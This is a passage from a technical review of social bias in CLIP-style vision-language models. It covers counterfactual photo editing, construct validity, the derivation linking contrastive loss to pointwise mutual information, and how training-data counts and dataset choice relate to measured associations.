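Editing real photographs is another way to hold everything but the group constant. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started with 48 photos of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. An image editor made ten versions of each photo, showing a man and a woman of each of five races. It changed only the face and kept the clothing, background, pose and lighting the same. In a quality check, 97.9% of the 480 images showed the intended race and gender.

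Instead of measuring embeddings, the team used these images to question five models that generate text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, a model chose between two versions of the same photo. The models favoured the male versions when asked who earned more, and the female versions when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. High income and safety are both pleasant, which is another reason to doubt that "which gender is more pleasant?" has one answer.

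Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on the edited photos with its answers on VisBias, an existing set of ordinary photos. In the table, a higher figure means that the answers for a group differed more from the answers overall.

| Group | Salary, ordinary photos | Salary, edited photos | Education, ordinary photos | Education, edited photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
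| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every group's figure was lower with the edited photos, which suggests that clothing and setting produced much of the apparent bias. For education, three of the seven figures were higher with the edited photos, so uncontrolled details can also hide a difference. However, the two sets differ in the people and scenes they show, as well as in whether such details were controlled.

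The editing may slightly change a person's apparent age or expression, and because the editor is an AI model, it could also add stereotyped features. Chen and colleagues checked for changes in expression and report that their main findings held.

The same images would suit a test of CLIP-style models. Subtracting the valence scores of two versions of the same photo would largely cancel the effects of the suit, office and lamp, which remain when a set of unrelated portraits represents each group.

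### Checks for construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. Li and colleagues propose that researchers publish five kinds of evidence of construct validity with any social measure based on embeddings. The table applies their list to the tests on the 131 models.

| Check | Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the result survive small, reasonable changes in method? | The averages mostly kept their direction when the attributes changed |
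| Convergent validity | Does it match an independent measure of the same concept? | The direction of published IATs, but no human scores for the same faces and names |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | Does it reflect more than nuisance features? | No test for smiling, brightness or name frequency |
| Known groups | Does it separate cases that everyone agrees on? | Flowers and instruments pass in all modality combinations |
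| Predictive validity | Does it relate to later outcomes as theory predicts? | Correlations with performance on image tasks, in different directions for different categories |

Li and colleagues regard the third check as the most informative. They examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts in text. Eleven papers fully demonstrated reliability, and one fully demonstrated convergent validity. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, although 11 offered partial evidence of it. The biggest gap was in predictive validity, which 13 papers didn't substantially assess. The team judged each paper as "yes", "partial" or "no" to get these counts, and suggests that future work use independent raters.

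They tried two of the checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight variants of the method agreed well on 2,000 comments (0.85 on a scale where 0.75 is good). Features representing a comment's topic explained 78% of the variation in the score, which would be a serious failure if those features were separate from gratitude. But they came from word counts, so they probably included the word "thanks" itself, and the comments with the clearest gratitude were ones like "Thanks!!" The check can separate a concept from nuisance features only if researchers first decide correctly which is which.

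For faces that decision is easier, since a smile is not part of anyone's race or age. Researchers could have people rate each photo for smiling and measure its brightness, then see whether race or age still predicts the valence score after controlling for both. Twelve photos are too few for this, but the 597 portraits that Ghate and colleagues used in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* would be enough.

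## Why would training data shape a model's similarities?

In theory, the loss function used to train CLIP-style models gives an image and a text a higher cosine similarity the more often they occur together relative to chance. A test that compares photos with words would then measure how the balance of pleasant and unpleasant captions differs between two groups. Real models only approximate this, and the theory directly covers only half of the 26 tests on the 131 models.

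### The contrastive loss

A training program adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. CLIP's loss is contrastive, which means that it depends on how real pairs score against false ones. Let s(i, k) be the cosine similarity of image i and text k. The model's probability that text k is the partner of image i is

P(text k | image i) = exp(s(i, k)/τ) / [sum of exp(s(i, j)/τ) over all texts j in the batch]

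The probability of an image given a text has the same form, with the sum running over images. The loss averages both directions:

L = −½ × [mean of ln P(text i | image i) + mean of ln P(image i | text i)]

The temperature, τ, controls how much a small difference in cosine matters. Suppose a photo of a rose has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with a caption about a wasp and 0.25 with one about a violin. The model gives the right caption a probability of 45% at a temperature of 0.07 and 88% at 0.01.

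Radford and colleagues trained the temperature along with the encoders. It started at 0.07, and they kept it from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable. According to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), the temperature was at that limit when CLIP's training ended. At a temperature of 0.01, if one caption's cosine similarity to an image is 0.01 higher than another's, the model makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

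### From the loss to pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, c) = ln [p(x, c) / (p(x) × p(c))]

For example, if 1% of photos show roses and 2% of captions contain "lovely", 0.02% of pairs would have both under independence. If 0.06% actually do, the PMI is ln 3, or about 1.10.

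van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out which scores minimise a contrastive loss. They were training models to predict, for instance, the next part of a sound recording, but the argument also applies to captions.

Take one caption, c, and a batch of photos. One photo came with the caption, and the program drew the others at random from the training set. If photo i is the real partner, the probability of drawing this batch is p(xᵢ|c) multiplied by p(xⱼ) for every other photo. Dividing by the product of p(x) for all the photos leaves the ratio rᵢ = p(xᵢ|c)/p(xᵢ). Each photo was equally likely to be the partner at the start, so

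P(photo i is the partner) = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

Suppose the caption appears with photos like the first one eight times as often as chance would predict, and with photos like the other two exactly as often as chance would predict. The first photo then has an 8/10 probability of being the caption's partner. No model can improve on that estimate from the photos and caption alone.

CLIP's formula for the probability has exp(s/τ) where this one has r. The two agree in every batch if exp(s/τ) equals r times a constant. Since p(x|c)/p(x) is the same as p(x, c)/(p(x) × p(c)), taking logarithms gives

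s(x, c)/τ = PMI(x, c) + constant

The batch size does not appear in the result, so a larger batch doesn't change the ideal scores.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) points out that with only one direction of the loss, the "constant" could differ from caption to caption. CLIP's loss has two directions, one permitting an error that varies with the caption and the other an error that varies with the image, so only a single constant for all pairs satisfies both. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states the result for this two-way loss. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) extends the link to SigLIP, whose loss treats each image-text pair as a separate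 yes-or-no question.

The frequencies in the formula come from the training set after the developers have filtered it. If they drop half of the unflattering captions about one group, the ideal similarities change, even though the web and people's attitudes stay the same.

### The earlier result for word vectors

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, had already found a similar link in skip-gram with negative sampling, a popular way to train word vectors. The method gives each word two vectors, one as a word and one as context for its neighbours. For every real pair of a word and a neighbour, it also draws k random neighbours. Levy and Goldberg proved that the ideal inner product of a word vector and a context vector is PMI − ln k.

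The theory fits some tests of CLIP-style models better than it fits the earlier tests of word vectors. Researchers usually discard the context vectors and compare word vectors with each other, but the proof covers products of a word vector and a context vector. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that the method places similar words close together. Ethayarajh and colleagues get around this by assuming that each context vector is a fixed multiple of the corresponding word vector. A test that compares photos with captions in a CLIP-style model needs no such assumption, because the training loss uses the same photo-caption cosines that the test measures.

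### What an association test then measures

Take a photo x, a pleasant caption a and an unpleasant caption b. Under the ideal formula, the difference between the photo's two cosines is

s(x, a) − s(x, b) = τ × {ln [p(a|x)/p(b|x)] − ln [p(a)/p(b)]}

The photo's frequency cancels out. The first logarithm is the balance of pleasant and unpleasant captions for photos like x, and the second is the same balance across the whole training set. In a single-category test, a score of zero would therefore mean "as pleasant as the average training image" rather than "neutral".

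An embedding association test (EAT) subtracts the same quantity for a photo y from the other group. The balance in the whole training set is the same in both, so it cancels as well:

[s(x, a) − s(x, b)] − [s(y, a) − s(y, b)] = τ × ln {[p(a|x)/p(b|x)] / [p(a|y)/p(b|y)]}

The last logarithm is a log odds ratio. Suppose that, of every thousand captions of group X, 30 are pleasant and 10 unpleasant, while group Y has 20 of each. The odds of pleasant to unpleasant are 3 for X and 1 for Y, so the log odds ratio is ln 3, or about 1.10. Multiplying by a temperature of 0.01 gives a cosine gap of about 0.011. The table shows three variations.

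| Group X, per 1,000 captions | Group Y, per 1,000 captions | Log odds ratio | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pleasant, 10 unpleasant | 20 pleasant, 20 unpleasant | 1.10 | 0.011 |
| 3 pleasant, 1 unpleasant | 20 pleasant, 20 unpleasant | 1.10 | 0.011 |
| 30 pleasant, 10 unpleasant | 60 pleasant, 20 unpleasant | 0 | 0 |
| 21 pleasant, 20 unpleasant | 20 pleasant, 20 unpleasant | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

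The second row gives the same result as the first, although group X has a tenth as many emotive captions. In the third row, Y has twice as many captions of both kinds, and the test detects nothing. How often a group appears in the training set doesn't affect the result either. An EAT would therefore miss one kind of unfairness, where people rarely photograph or describe a group.

Taking the difference between groups also removes any error left by training that depends only on the photo or only on the caption.

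Even a gap as small as 0.011 can produce a large effect size d if the scores within each group vary little. With a within-group standard deviation of 0.005, d is about 1.48, and with 0.02 it is about 0.53. The gap in the last row would also give a d of 1.48 if the scores varied correspondingly less, so a large d doesn't imply that the captions are lopsided. Dividing the cosine gap by the temperature and taking the exponential would be more informative. For the first row, this recovers the odds ratio of 3, which could be interpreted in terms of the captions if the model were close to the ideal.

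The example also treats each group as uniform. A real test averages the logarithms over individual photos and words, which gives a somewhat different figure from pooling all of a group's captions and taking one logarithm.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

Uchiyama and colleagues applied the theory by using the exponential formula to turn similarities from an existing CLIP model into weights, then training new models with those weights to favour one subject. With the prompt "A photo of pets", the new model was 2 to 8 percentage points better than an unweighted one at recognising cat and dog breeds at some stages of training. This fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, because another sensible measure of relevance might have helped as much. The weights also weren't the ratios in the theory, because the team multiplied the cosines by 10 to avoid numerical overflow, instead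 of by the roughly 100 that CLIP uses.

A more basic difficulty is that nearly every photo in a training set has only one caption. If all 400 million of CLIP's pairs were unique, the PMI calculated from raw counts would be ln 400,000,000, or about 19.8, for each real pair and minus infinity for every other combination. These values would contain no information about roses in general. The theory uses frequencies from an idealised population of images and texts, which a model can estimate only by treating similar items alike.

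A test photo therefore stands for many training photos, and the encoders determine which ones. They might treat portraits as similar because of age, a smile, a white background or the style of a passport photo. The test texts raise the same issue, since few people would caption a picture "This is the word hugs". Under the formula, captions of similar images matter, but it doesn't define "similar", and two architectures trained on identical data could treat different images as similar.

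The size of the embeddings also limits how closely a model's similarities can match the PMI. Ten thousand images and ten thousand captions have 100 million similarities between them, but with 1,024 numbers per embedding, a model has only about 20 million numbers to produce them from. Uesaka and colleagues show that if the PMI values form a table with no redundancy, embeddings with d dimensions can't match it exactly for more than d + 1 pairs. They designed richer embeddings that can come as close to the PMI as desired. In models trained on three million pairs, these raised the average accuracy of simple classifiers built on the image embeddings from 67.0% to at most 69.0%. A version without the component that removes the limit reached 67.4%. The limit thus seems to lower classification accuracy slightly, but nobody has measured its effect on association tests.

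Training may also fail to find the best solution possible with a given number of dimensions. When Levy and Goldberg trained word vectors on Wikipedia, the objective was 6% to 7% away from its ideal value with 1,000 dimensions and 8% to 39% away with 100. Errors on frequent word pairs increase the loss more than errors on rare pairs, so the vectors fit rare pairs worst. If CLIP-style models behave similarly, their associations with groups that seldom appear in the data will match the co-occurrence counts least closely.

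### Tests the loss doesn't cover

CLIP's loss never compares two images or two texts, so the derivation applies directly only to the 13 tests that compare images with texts.

Training constrains the other similarities indirectly. If two photos match every caption equally well, they must have the same cosine with every text embedding. If the text embeddings span the space, the two photos must then have the same embedding. Otherwise, their embeddings can differ without affecting the loss. For example, suppose the third number in every text embedding is zero. Images at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) then have identical cosines with every text, but their cosine with each other is −0.28.

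Images can differ along these directions in ways that captions rarely mention, such as lighting. This could help explain why the race result for photos reversed between pleasant pictures and pleasant words, since only the comparison with words uses similarities that the loss adjusts directly. The all-image result is therefore weaker evidence about how people caption photos of each group.

### The gap between images and texts

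A CLIP-style model has one shared space, but its images and texts occupy separate regions of it, so even a photo and its own caption can lie far apart. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes these regions as two narrow cones, and researchers call the separation the modality gap. They often measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) does.

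This is consistent with the theory because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Lowering every image-text cosine by 0.3 would leave all the probabilities unchanged and would change only the constant in "PMI plus a constant".

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues, who first described it, suggested that the two encoders start in different cones because of their random weights and that training preserves the separation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including the loss, the temperature, insufficient training, and captions that leave out much of what an image shows. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that nobody yet understands in detail how the gap arises.

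For an EAT, the cause matters less than whether the gap is the same for both groups. If every image embedding shifts by the same vector g, each photo's score changes by

g · (average pleasant text − average unpleasant text)

This amount is the same for every photo, so it changes neither the difference between the groups nor d. (Scaling the shifted embeddings back to length 1 would alter the result slightly.) The same holds when the targets are texts and the attributes are images. But the gap can move the zero point of a single-category score, and it would invalidate a test that represented one group by photos and the other by names, because only one group's embeddings would contain the shift.

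### Direct and indirect co-occurrence

Direct co-occurrence means that two things appear in the same training pair, such as a woman in a photo and "gentle" in its caption. Indirect co-occurrence means that both are linked to a third thing. In an example from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, a model might associate pilots with men even if its dataset showed equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machinery and other pictures show men with machines.

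In the ideal solution, this indirect route would have no effect, because a pair's score depends only on how often that pair occurs. A real model has too few dimensions to treat every pair separately and must score combinations it has never seen, so other pairs also influence the score. The generalisation that lets a CLIP-style model recognise a new photo of a rose can also transfer an association from machines to pilots.

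Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how far word vectors depart from direct counts. They trained vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's association with gender in the vectors to the association calculated from the counts alone. The table gives the average size of the association, ignoring its direction.

| Type of word | Number of words | From the counts | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
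| Neutral, such as "ballpark" | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |

On average, the vectors matched the counts for neutral words but roughly doubled the association for the other two types. The calculation from counts assumes two constants, but they rescale all words alike, so they can't explain why the association grew for only some types of word. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect co-occurrence. "Nurse" and "woman" share many neighbouring words, which can pull their vectors closer together than their direct co-occurrence would.

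Individual words varied widely. "Nurse" leaned towards women by 0.190 in the counts and by 1.047 in the vectors. "Doctor" also leaned towards women, but less in the vectors (0.059) than in the counts (0.135). "Architect" leaned towards women by 0.063 in the counts but towards men by 0.162 in the vectors. A change like this could turn an agreement into a disagreement with no change in the direct counts.

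CLIP-style models may amplify associations more or less than these word vectors do. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted direct co-occurrences in a full training set for such models but left indirect ones to future work.

The theory predicts that if captions of one group are more often pleasant, tests that compare photos with words should tend to associate that group more with pleasant words. A complete lack of any such relationship would be strong evidence against the theory. But the theory doesn't specify how much of an association comes from direct co-occurrence. A d of 0.5 for race could come almost entirely from captions of people in the two groups, or mostly from captions of other things that the encoders represent similarly.

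## Do counts in the training data predict the associations?

For gender and social roles, counts in the training data predict much of what a CLIP-style model associates with women or men. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often women appear in images whose captions include each of more than 2,000 words. These counts accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words in the model's gender associations. They didn't run the same test for valence, which the 26 tests on the 131 models measure, and their analysis of race was inconclusive.

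### Labelling 200 million people

OpenAI has not released the data it used to train CLIP, so researchers use open datasets such as LAION-400M to compare data with models. In an early study, Hamidieh and colleagues counted pronouns in LAION-400M captions that mentioned one of seven occupations. Female pronouns made up 69% of the pronouns counted for "nurse" and 26% for "CEO". However, the team had picked occupations for which CLIP already showed a strong gender association. Testing whether counts predict associations also requires words with weak associations or none.

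Pronouns are also a poor guide to the gender of the people pictured, because people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

Girrbach and colleagues therefore labelled the images themselves. They had about 376 million of the image-text pairs, because some of the dataset's links no longer worked. An object detector drew boxes around roughly 270 million people, and the team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

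To label gender, the team first had each of three language models that accept images label three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" (for several people) or "unclear". The team then selected 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed and used most of them to adapt SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, into a classifier that labelled the whole dataset.

The procedure for race and ethnicity was similar but had seven categories and also required the caption to mention a related country or group. For example, a picture with "India" in its caption became a training example only if all three models classified it as "South Asian". The models' labels matched the caption for 33.5% of the candidate boxes for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino". The classifier was therefore trained on pictures of people whose appearance fits a category especially clearly.

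The table shows how well the automatic labels did. Only the first four rows compare them with human judgements, using two photo collections, Phase and FACET.

| What the team checked | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people in Phase | Boxes checked by people | 98% found |
| Finding people in FACET | Boxes checked by people | 95% found |
| Gender in Phase | Human labels | 95% correct |
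| Gender in FACET | Human labels | 90% correct |
| Gender in LAION-400M | Labels the language models agreed on | 97% correct |
| Race and ethnicity in LAION-400M | Labels the language models agreed on | 87% correct |

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score on FACET to errors in its human labels, because several other models also disagreed with 10% to 13% of those labels. Some of the labels the researchers inspected looked wrong. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

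About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier labelled 28% of people as White, roughly four times the share it labelled as Black, the next largest group. It labelled race or ethnicity as unclear for more than half.

### Comparing the counts with the model

The main comparison uses 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which appears at least 100 times in the dataset. For each word, Girrbach and colleagues selected the images that had the word in the caption and showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that showed women. For example, if 100 images for "sailor" showed only women and 300 showed only men, the share would be 25%.

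The team measured bias in the model with the single-category test, using the word as the target and images of women and men as the attributes. The result, d, is positive when the word lies closer to the images of women. The team calculated d with three sets of images: the computer-generated faces used by Hausladen and colleagues, photos from Phase, and photos from LAION-400M. For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the correlation between the share of women and d was 0.84 with the LAION-400M photos, and 0.75 and 0.80 with the other two sets. The R² values, which give the share of variance that a straight line accounts for, were 0.71, 0.57 and 0.64 respectively.

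The highest figure comes from photos that the model had probably seen in training. Those photos also show clothes and surroundings typical of the dataset, whereas the generated images show only faces. The two lower figures are therefore a better guide to how well the counts predict the model's associations with new photos.

The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models, so the result probably does not depend on one architecture, although the models learned from the same or similar captions. Correlations were lower for 356 words from Hamidieh and colleagues' list. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this is because the list has more adjectives, which often describe things other than people. "Rich", for instance, could describe a cake.

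They also tested two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, making 100 pictures for each word and counting how many showed women. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so some of its associations may come from CLIP's unpublished training data rather than from the generator's own training images.

### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

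Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that direct co-occurrence can linearly explain 60–70% of gender bias in the models. The percentage is R². To calculate it, a program fits a straight line that predicts each word's d from its share of women, then compares the line's errors with the original variation in d. Here is an invented example with four words:

| Word | Share of women | d in the model | Prediction | Error |
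|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 20% | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Lawyer | 40% | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| Teacher | 60% | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| Nurse | 80% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The four values of d average zero, and their squares sum to 0.34. The squared errors sum to 0.098, so R² is 1 − 0.098/0.34 = 0.71, the square of the correlation (0.84).

So "60–70% of gender bias" refers to the variation in bias between words, not to the share of bias that the data cause. The data could cause every association in the model and R² could still be 0.71, if some associations came from patterns more complex than direct co-occurrence. The figure also isn't a share of harm or of biased search results.

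R² also doesn't show whether a model amplifies the bias in its data. If every d in the example doubled, the slope of the line would double, but R² would still be 0.71.

R² also depends on the choice of words. Adding words that specify a gender, such as "princess", would probably raise it, because such words fall near one extreme in both the counts and the model. A narrower list can lower it. When Girrbach and colleagues tested 59 crime words, nearly all of them leaned towards men in both the data and the model, but the correlation was low. They attribute this to the small sample. The narrow range probably matters too, since it leaves little variation to predict.

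Crime words also show that the correlation can be weak even when the data and the model agree almost perfectly in direction. In the invented example with four words, the correlation is strong but the agreement rate is only 50%, because "lawyer" and "teacher" lean one way in the data and the other way in the model.

Girrbach and colleagues plot which words in the main list lean the same way in the data and the model, but they don't report an agreement rate. If both measures followed bell curves centred on zero, correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 would imply agreement for about 77% to 82% of words. The 79% agreement with people falls within this range, but it concerns different words, associations and models.

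The true rate could differ because words that occur about equally often with women and men tend to lean towards men in CLIP. The model may have learned to treat men as the default. Or the chosen photos of men may lie closer to text in general, which would shift d for every word. A constant shift would change the agreement rate but not R².

### Negative captions and crime words

Caption sentiment is the evidence closest to the valence tests. Girrbach and colleagues scored it with VADER, a rule-based program that rates how positive or negative a text is, and left out captions with a neutral score. Of the remaining captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. The highest negative share, 40%, was for images of people the classifier labelled as Middle Eastern.

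With these figures, the theory that links cosine similarity to pointwise mutual information gives a rough prediction. Women have about 3.8 positive captions for each negative one, and men about 2.0. The log odds ratio is ln(3.8/2.0), or about 0.6, so at a temperature of 0.01 the ideal cosine gap would be about 0.006 in favour of women. On average, the 131 models do associate women more with pleasantness, if the main text of that study gives the sets in the right order. But a single comparison would match the predicted direction half the time by chance, and most of those models were trained on other datasets.

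The team also retrieved every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist". It compared each group's share of these images with its usual share in the dataset. Men's share was 57% higher. If men normally made up half of the images, for example, they would make up about 79% of those with crime words. The differences by race and ethnicity were:

| Group | Change in share |
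|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

On this evidence, a model trained on LAION-400M should associate words such as "murderer" and "homicide" more with photos of Black people than with photos of White people. Both words are among the unpleasant words in the valence tests. Yet when Ghate and colleagues compared photos of faces with words, the photos of African Americans were on average closer to the pleasant words. This may be because they used only six photos per group, or because crime words are too rare in captions to determine a group's overall valence.

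Girrbach and colleagues found large racial differences in the captions but couldn't establish whether those differences predict the models' associations, because too few of the words they studied occurred often enough with people who weren't White.

A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a suspect, and some of the 63 words, such as "battery" and "warrant", have other meanings. A caption about a war is negative whatever its writer thinks of the people shown. In descriptions of the images written by a language model, the team found that "firearms & weapons" and "military service" were among the topics most strongly linked to Middle Eastern men.

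Positive captions aren't always respectful. A second program, trained to recognise hate speech, scored captions of women higher than captions of men. Its developers had trained it on posts about women and immigrants, which may partly explain the difference. Many of the high scores came from sexual content. Women in LAION-400M therefore have both more positive captions and more hateful ones than men, and a single measure of valence can't represent both.

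### Could something else produce the correlation?

The labels come from models that may have the same biases as the models under study. Suppose 1,000 images for "nurse" show 700 women and 300 men, and the classifier labels 30 of the men as women because of their uniforms, which raises the measured share of women from 70% to 73%. If CLIP also associates nurses' uniforms with women, the error moves the count closer to CLIP's association and inflates the correlation between the two.

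Only errors that follow stereotypes have this effect. If the classifier mislabelled 5% of women and 5% of men whatever the caption, all the shares would move towards 50% in proportion to their distance from it, and the correlation would stay the same. The high accuracy on Phase limits how much stereotyped errors could matter, but accuracy for each occupation would be more informative. People could measure this by checking a few hundred images for each of several words, such as "nurse", "mechanic" and "CEO".

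An older model, CLIP, also influenced the counts, because it was used to decide which image-text pairs to keep in LAION-400M. If CLIP gave pictures of female nurses higher similarity scores than pictures of male nurses, the filter would have kept more of the pictures of female nurses. Some of the agreement between the dataset and later models could therefore come from CLIP's associations.

The counts may also describe the web in general rather than LAION-400M in particular. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix of people in CC12M, another collection of web images, and their counts from LAION-400M predicted the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a larger LAION dataset. If the same counts predicted associations equally well in models trained on quite different data, the correlation would be weak evidence for the influence of LAION-400M itself. Experiments that change the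 training data, covered in the next section, test the causal claim more directly.

### What could explain the rest

Part of the unexplained variance comes from how researchers measure associations. With the same model and counts, R² varied from 0.57 to 0.71 depending only on the photos used. The counts are also noisy. With 100 usable images, a share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and a caption can contain a word like "porter" without referring to the person in the picture.

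When Girrbach and colleagues fitted cubic curves instead of straight lines, R² rose by only one to three percentage points. But the curves showed that CLIP associates words with a very high share of men in the training data with men more strongly than a straight line predicts.

A mismatch between captions and test phrases could account for more. Seshadri and colleagues examined this for Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. They defined amplification as how much further the share of women is from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated images, the amplification is 15 percentage points. The table shows how the average amplification changed as they made the captions and prompts more alike.

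| Training captions and prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation, with standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, which the generator nearly always followed. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing different kinds of text.

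The same problem may affect the counts for CLIP. A photo captioned "female mechanic" counts towards the share of women for "mechanic", but the model can associate the woman with "female" instead of "mechanic", and the test uses only "mechanic". Counting only captions that don't mention gender would show whether this accounts for some of the unexplained variance.

Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect co-occurrence the most promising explanation to pursue. Colour may be an example. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models which generate text from images associate pink with women, probably because the two often appear together in training images. The gender associations came mainly from the vision encoder and were already present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions. If CLIP-style models learn the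 same link, they could associate jobs that involve pink uniforms with women for that reason alone.

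## Do the associations change when the training data change?

When researchers change the training data and retrain a model, its associations change but don't disappear. For example, balancing women and men across occupations in the data of one CLIP-style model reduced its strongest gender-occupation association by 12% to 28%, depending on the test photos. That experiment didn't measure valence, for which the evidence comes mostly from comparisons between finished models that differ in much more than their data.

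### Comparing 131 finished models

Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression to all 3,406 effect sizes. It predicts d from four properties of a model: its dataset family, its architecture family, its number of parameters and the number of image-text pairs in its dataset. The results fall into 20 groups, one for each combination of category and modality:

d = b₀ + dataset + architecture + (b₁ + u₁) × log(parameters) + (b₂ + u₂) × log(pairs) + u₀ + error

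The u terms vary by group, while the other coefficients are the same for every result. Tests on flowers can therefore have a higher average than tests on age, and their results can change more with dataset size. But the regression has only one coefficient for each dataset family, which is the same for tests on flowers and tests on people.

The coefficient for each dataset family measures its difference from CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs in which the developers replaced people's names with a generic marker. Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M as the baseline because they expected it to produce the least bias.

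| Dataset family | How the developers chose the pairs | Difference in d from CC12M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | A neural network trained to pick good pairs from CommonPool | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | A large web crawl, with simple filters | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged-2B | Several public sources combined | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | A filtered web crawl in over 100 languages | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
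| DataComp | Pairs from CommonPool, selected partly by CLIP similarity | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI | Pairs whose text matched a list of queries | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | Web pairs with high CLIP similarity | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced across a list of topics | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| YFCC15M | Flickr photos with English titles or descriptions | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

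All the differences except the one for YFCC15M (p = 0.028) are significant at the paper's threshold of 0.01. The seven architecture coefficients are smaller, between 0.06 and 0.16, and none is significant. The number of parameters has almost no effect (0.010, p = 0.589). Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset matters most and architecture matters little.

They also describe dataset size as not significant, but that depends on their strict threshold. Its coefficient is 0.062 per standard deviation of log size (p = 0.037, 95% interval 0.004 to 0.121), which many researchers would report as a small positive effect. The p-value for one architecture family, 0.041, also falls between the two usual thresholds.

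Seven of the nine dataset families have coefficients between 0.314 and 0.399, so they hardly differ from each other. Most of the dataset effect is a gap between the baseline, CC12M, and all the other families, plus a further gap between DFN and the rest. The baseline probably consists of very few models. The published standard errors for the dataset families range from 0.097 to 0.128, above the minimum of 0.087 expected if only one model, with 26 results, had been trained on CC12M. Overlap between the predictors could also have made the standard errors this large. If the CC12M models were unusual for a reason other than their training data, all nine differences would shift together.

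CC12M is also the smallest dataset for which the appendix gives a size, and YFCC15M, which has the lowest coefficient, is almost as small. The regression adjusts for size, but it has to estimate the effect of size from the other families and extend it to CC12M. CC12M also contains few names, so its models may have learned too little about names to give strong results on the tests that use them.

Developers also trained the model families differently. Those who used Merged-2B started from an existing image encoder instead of random weights. *DataComp* (2023) describes models that were trained on images with blurred faces and still classified people's race, gender and age well above chance. A dataset coefficient can include the effects of such choices as well as those of the captions' content.

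### Does a higher d mean more bias?

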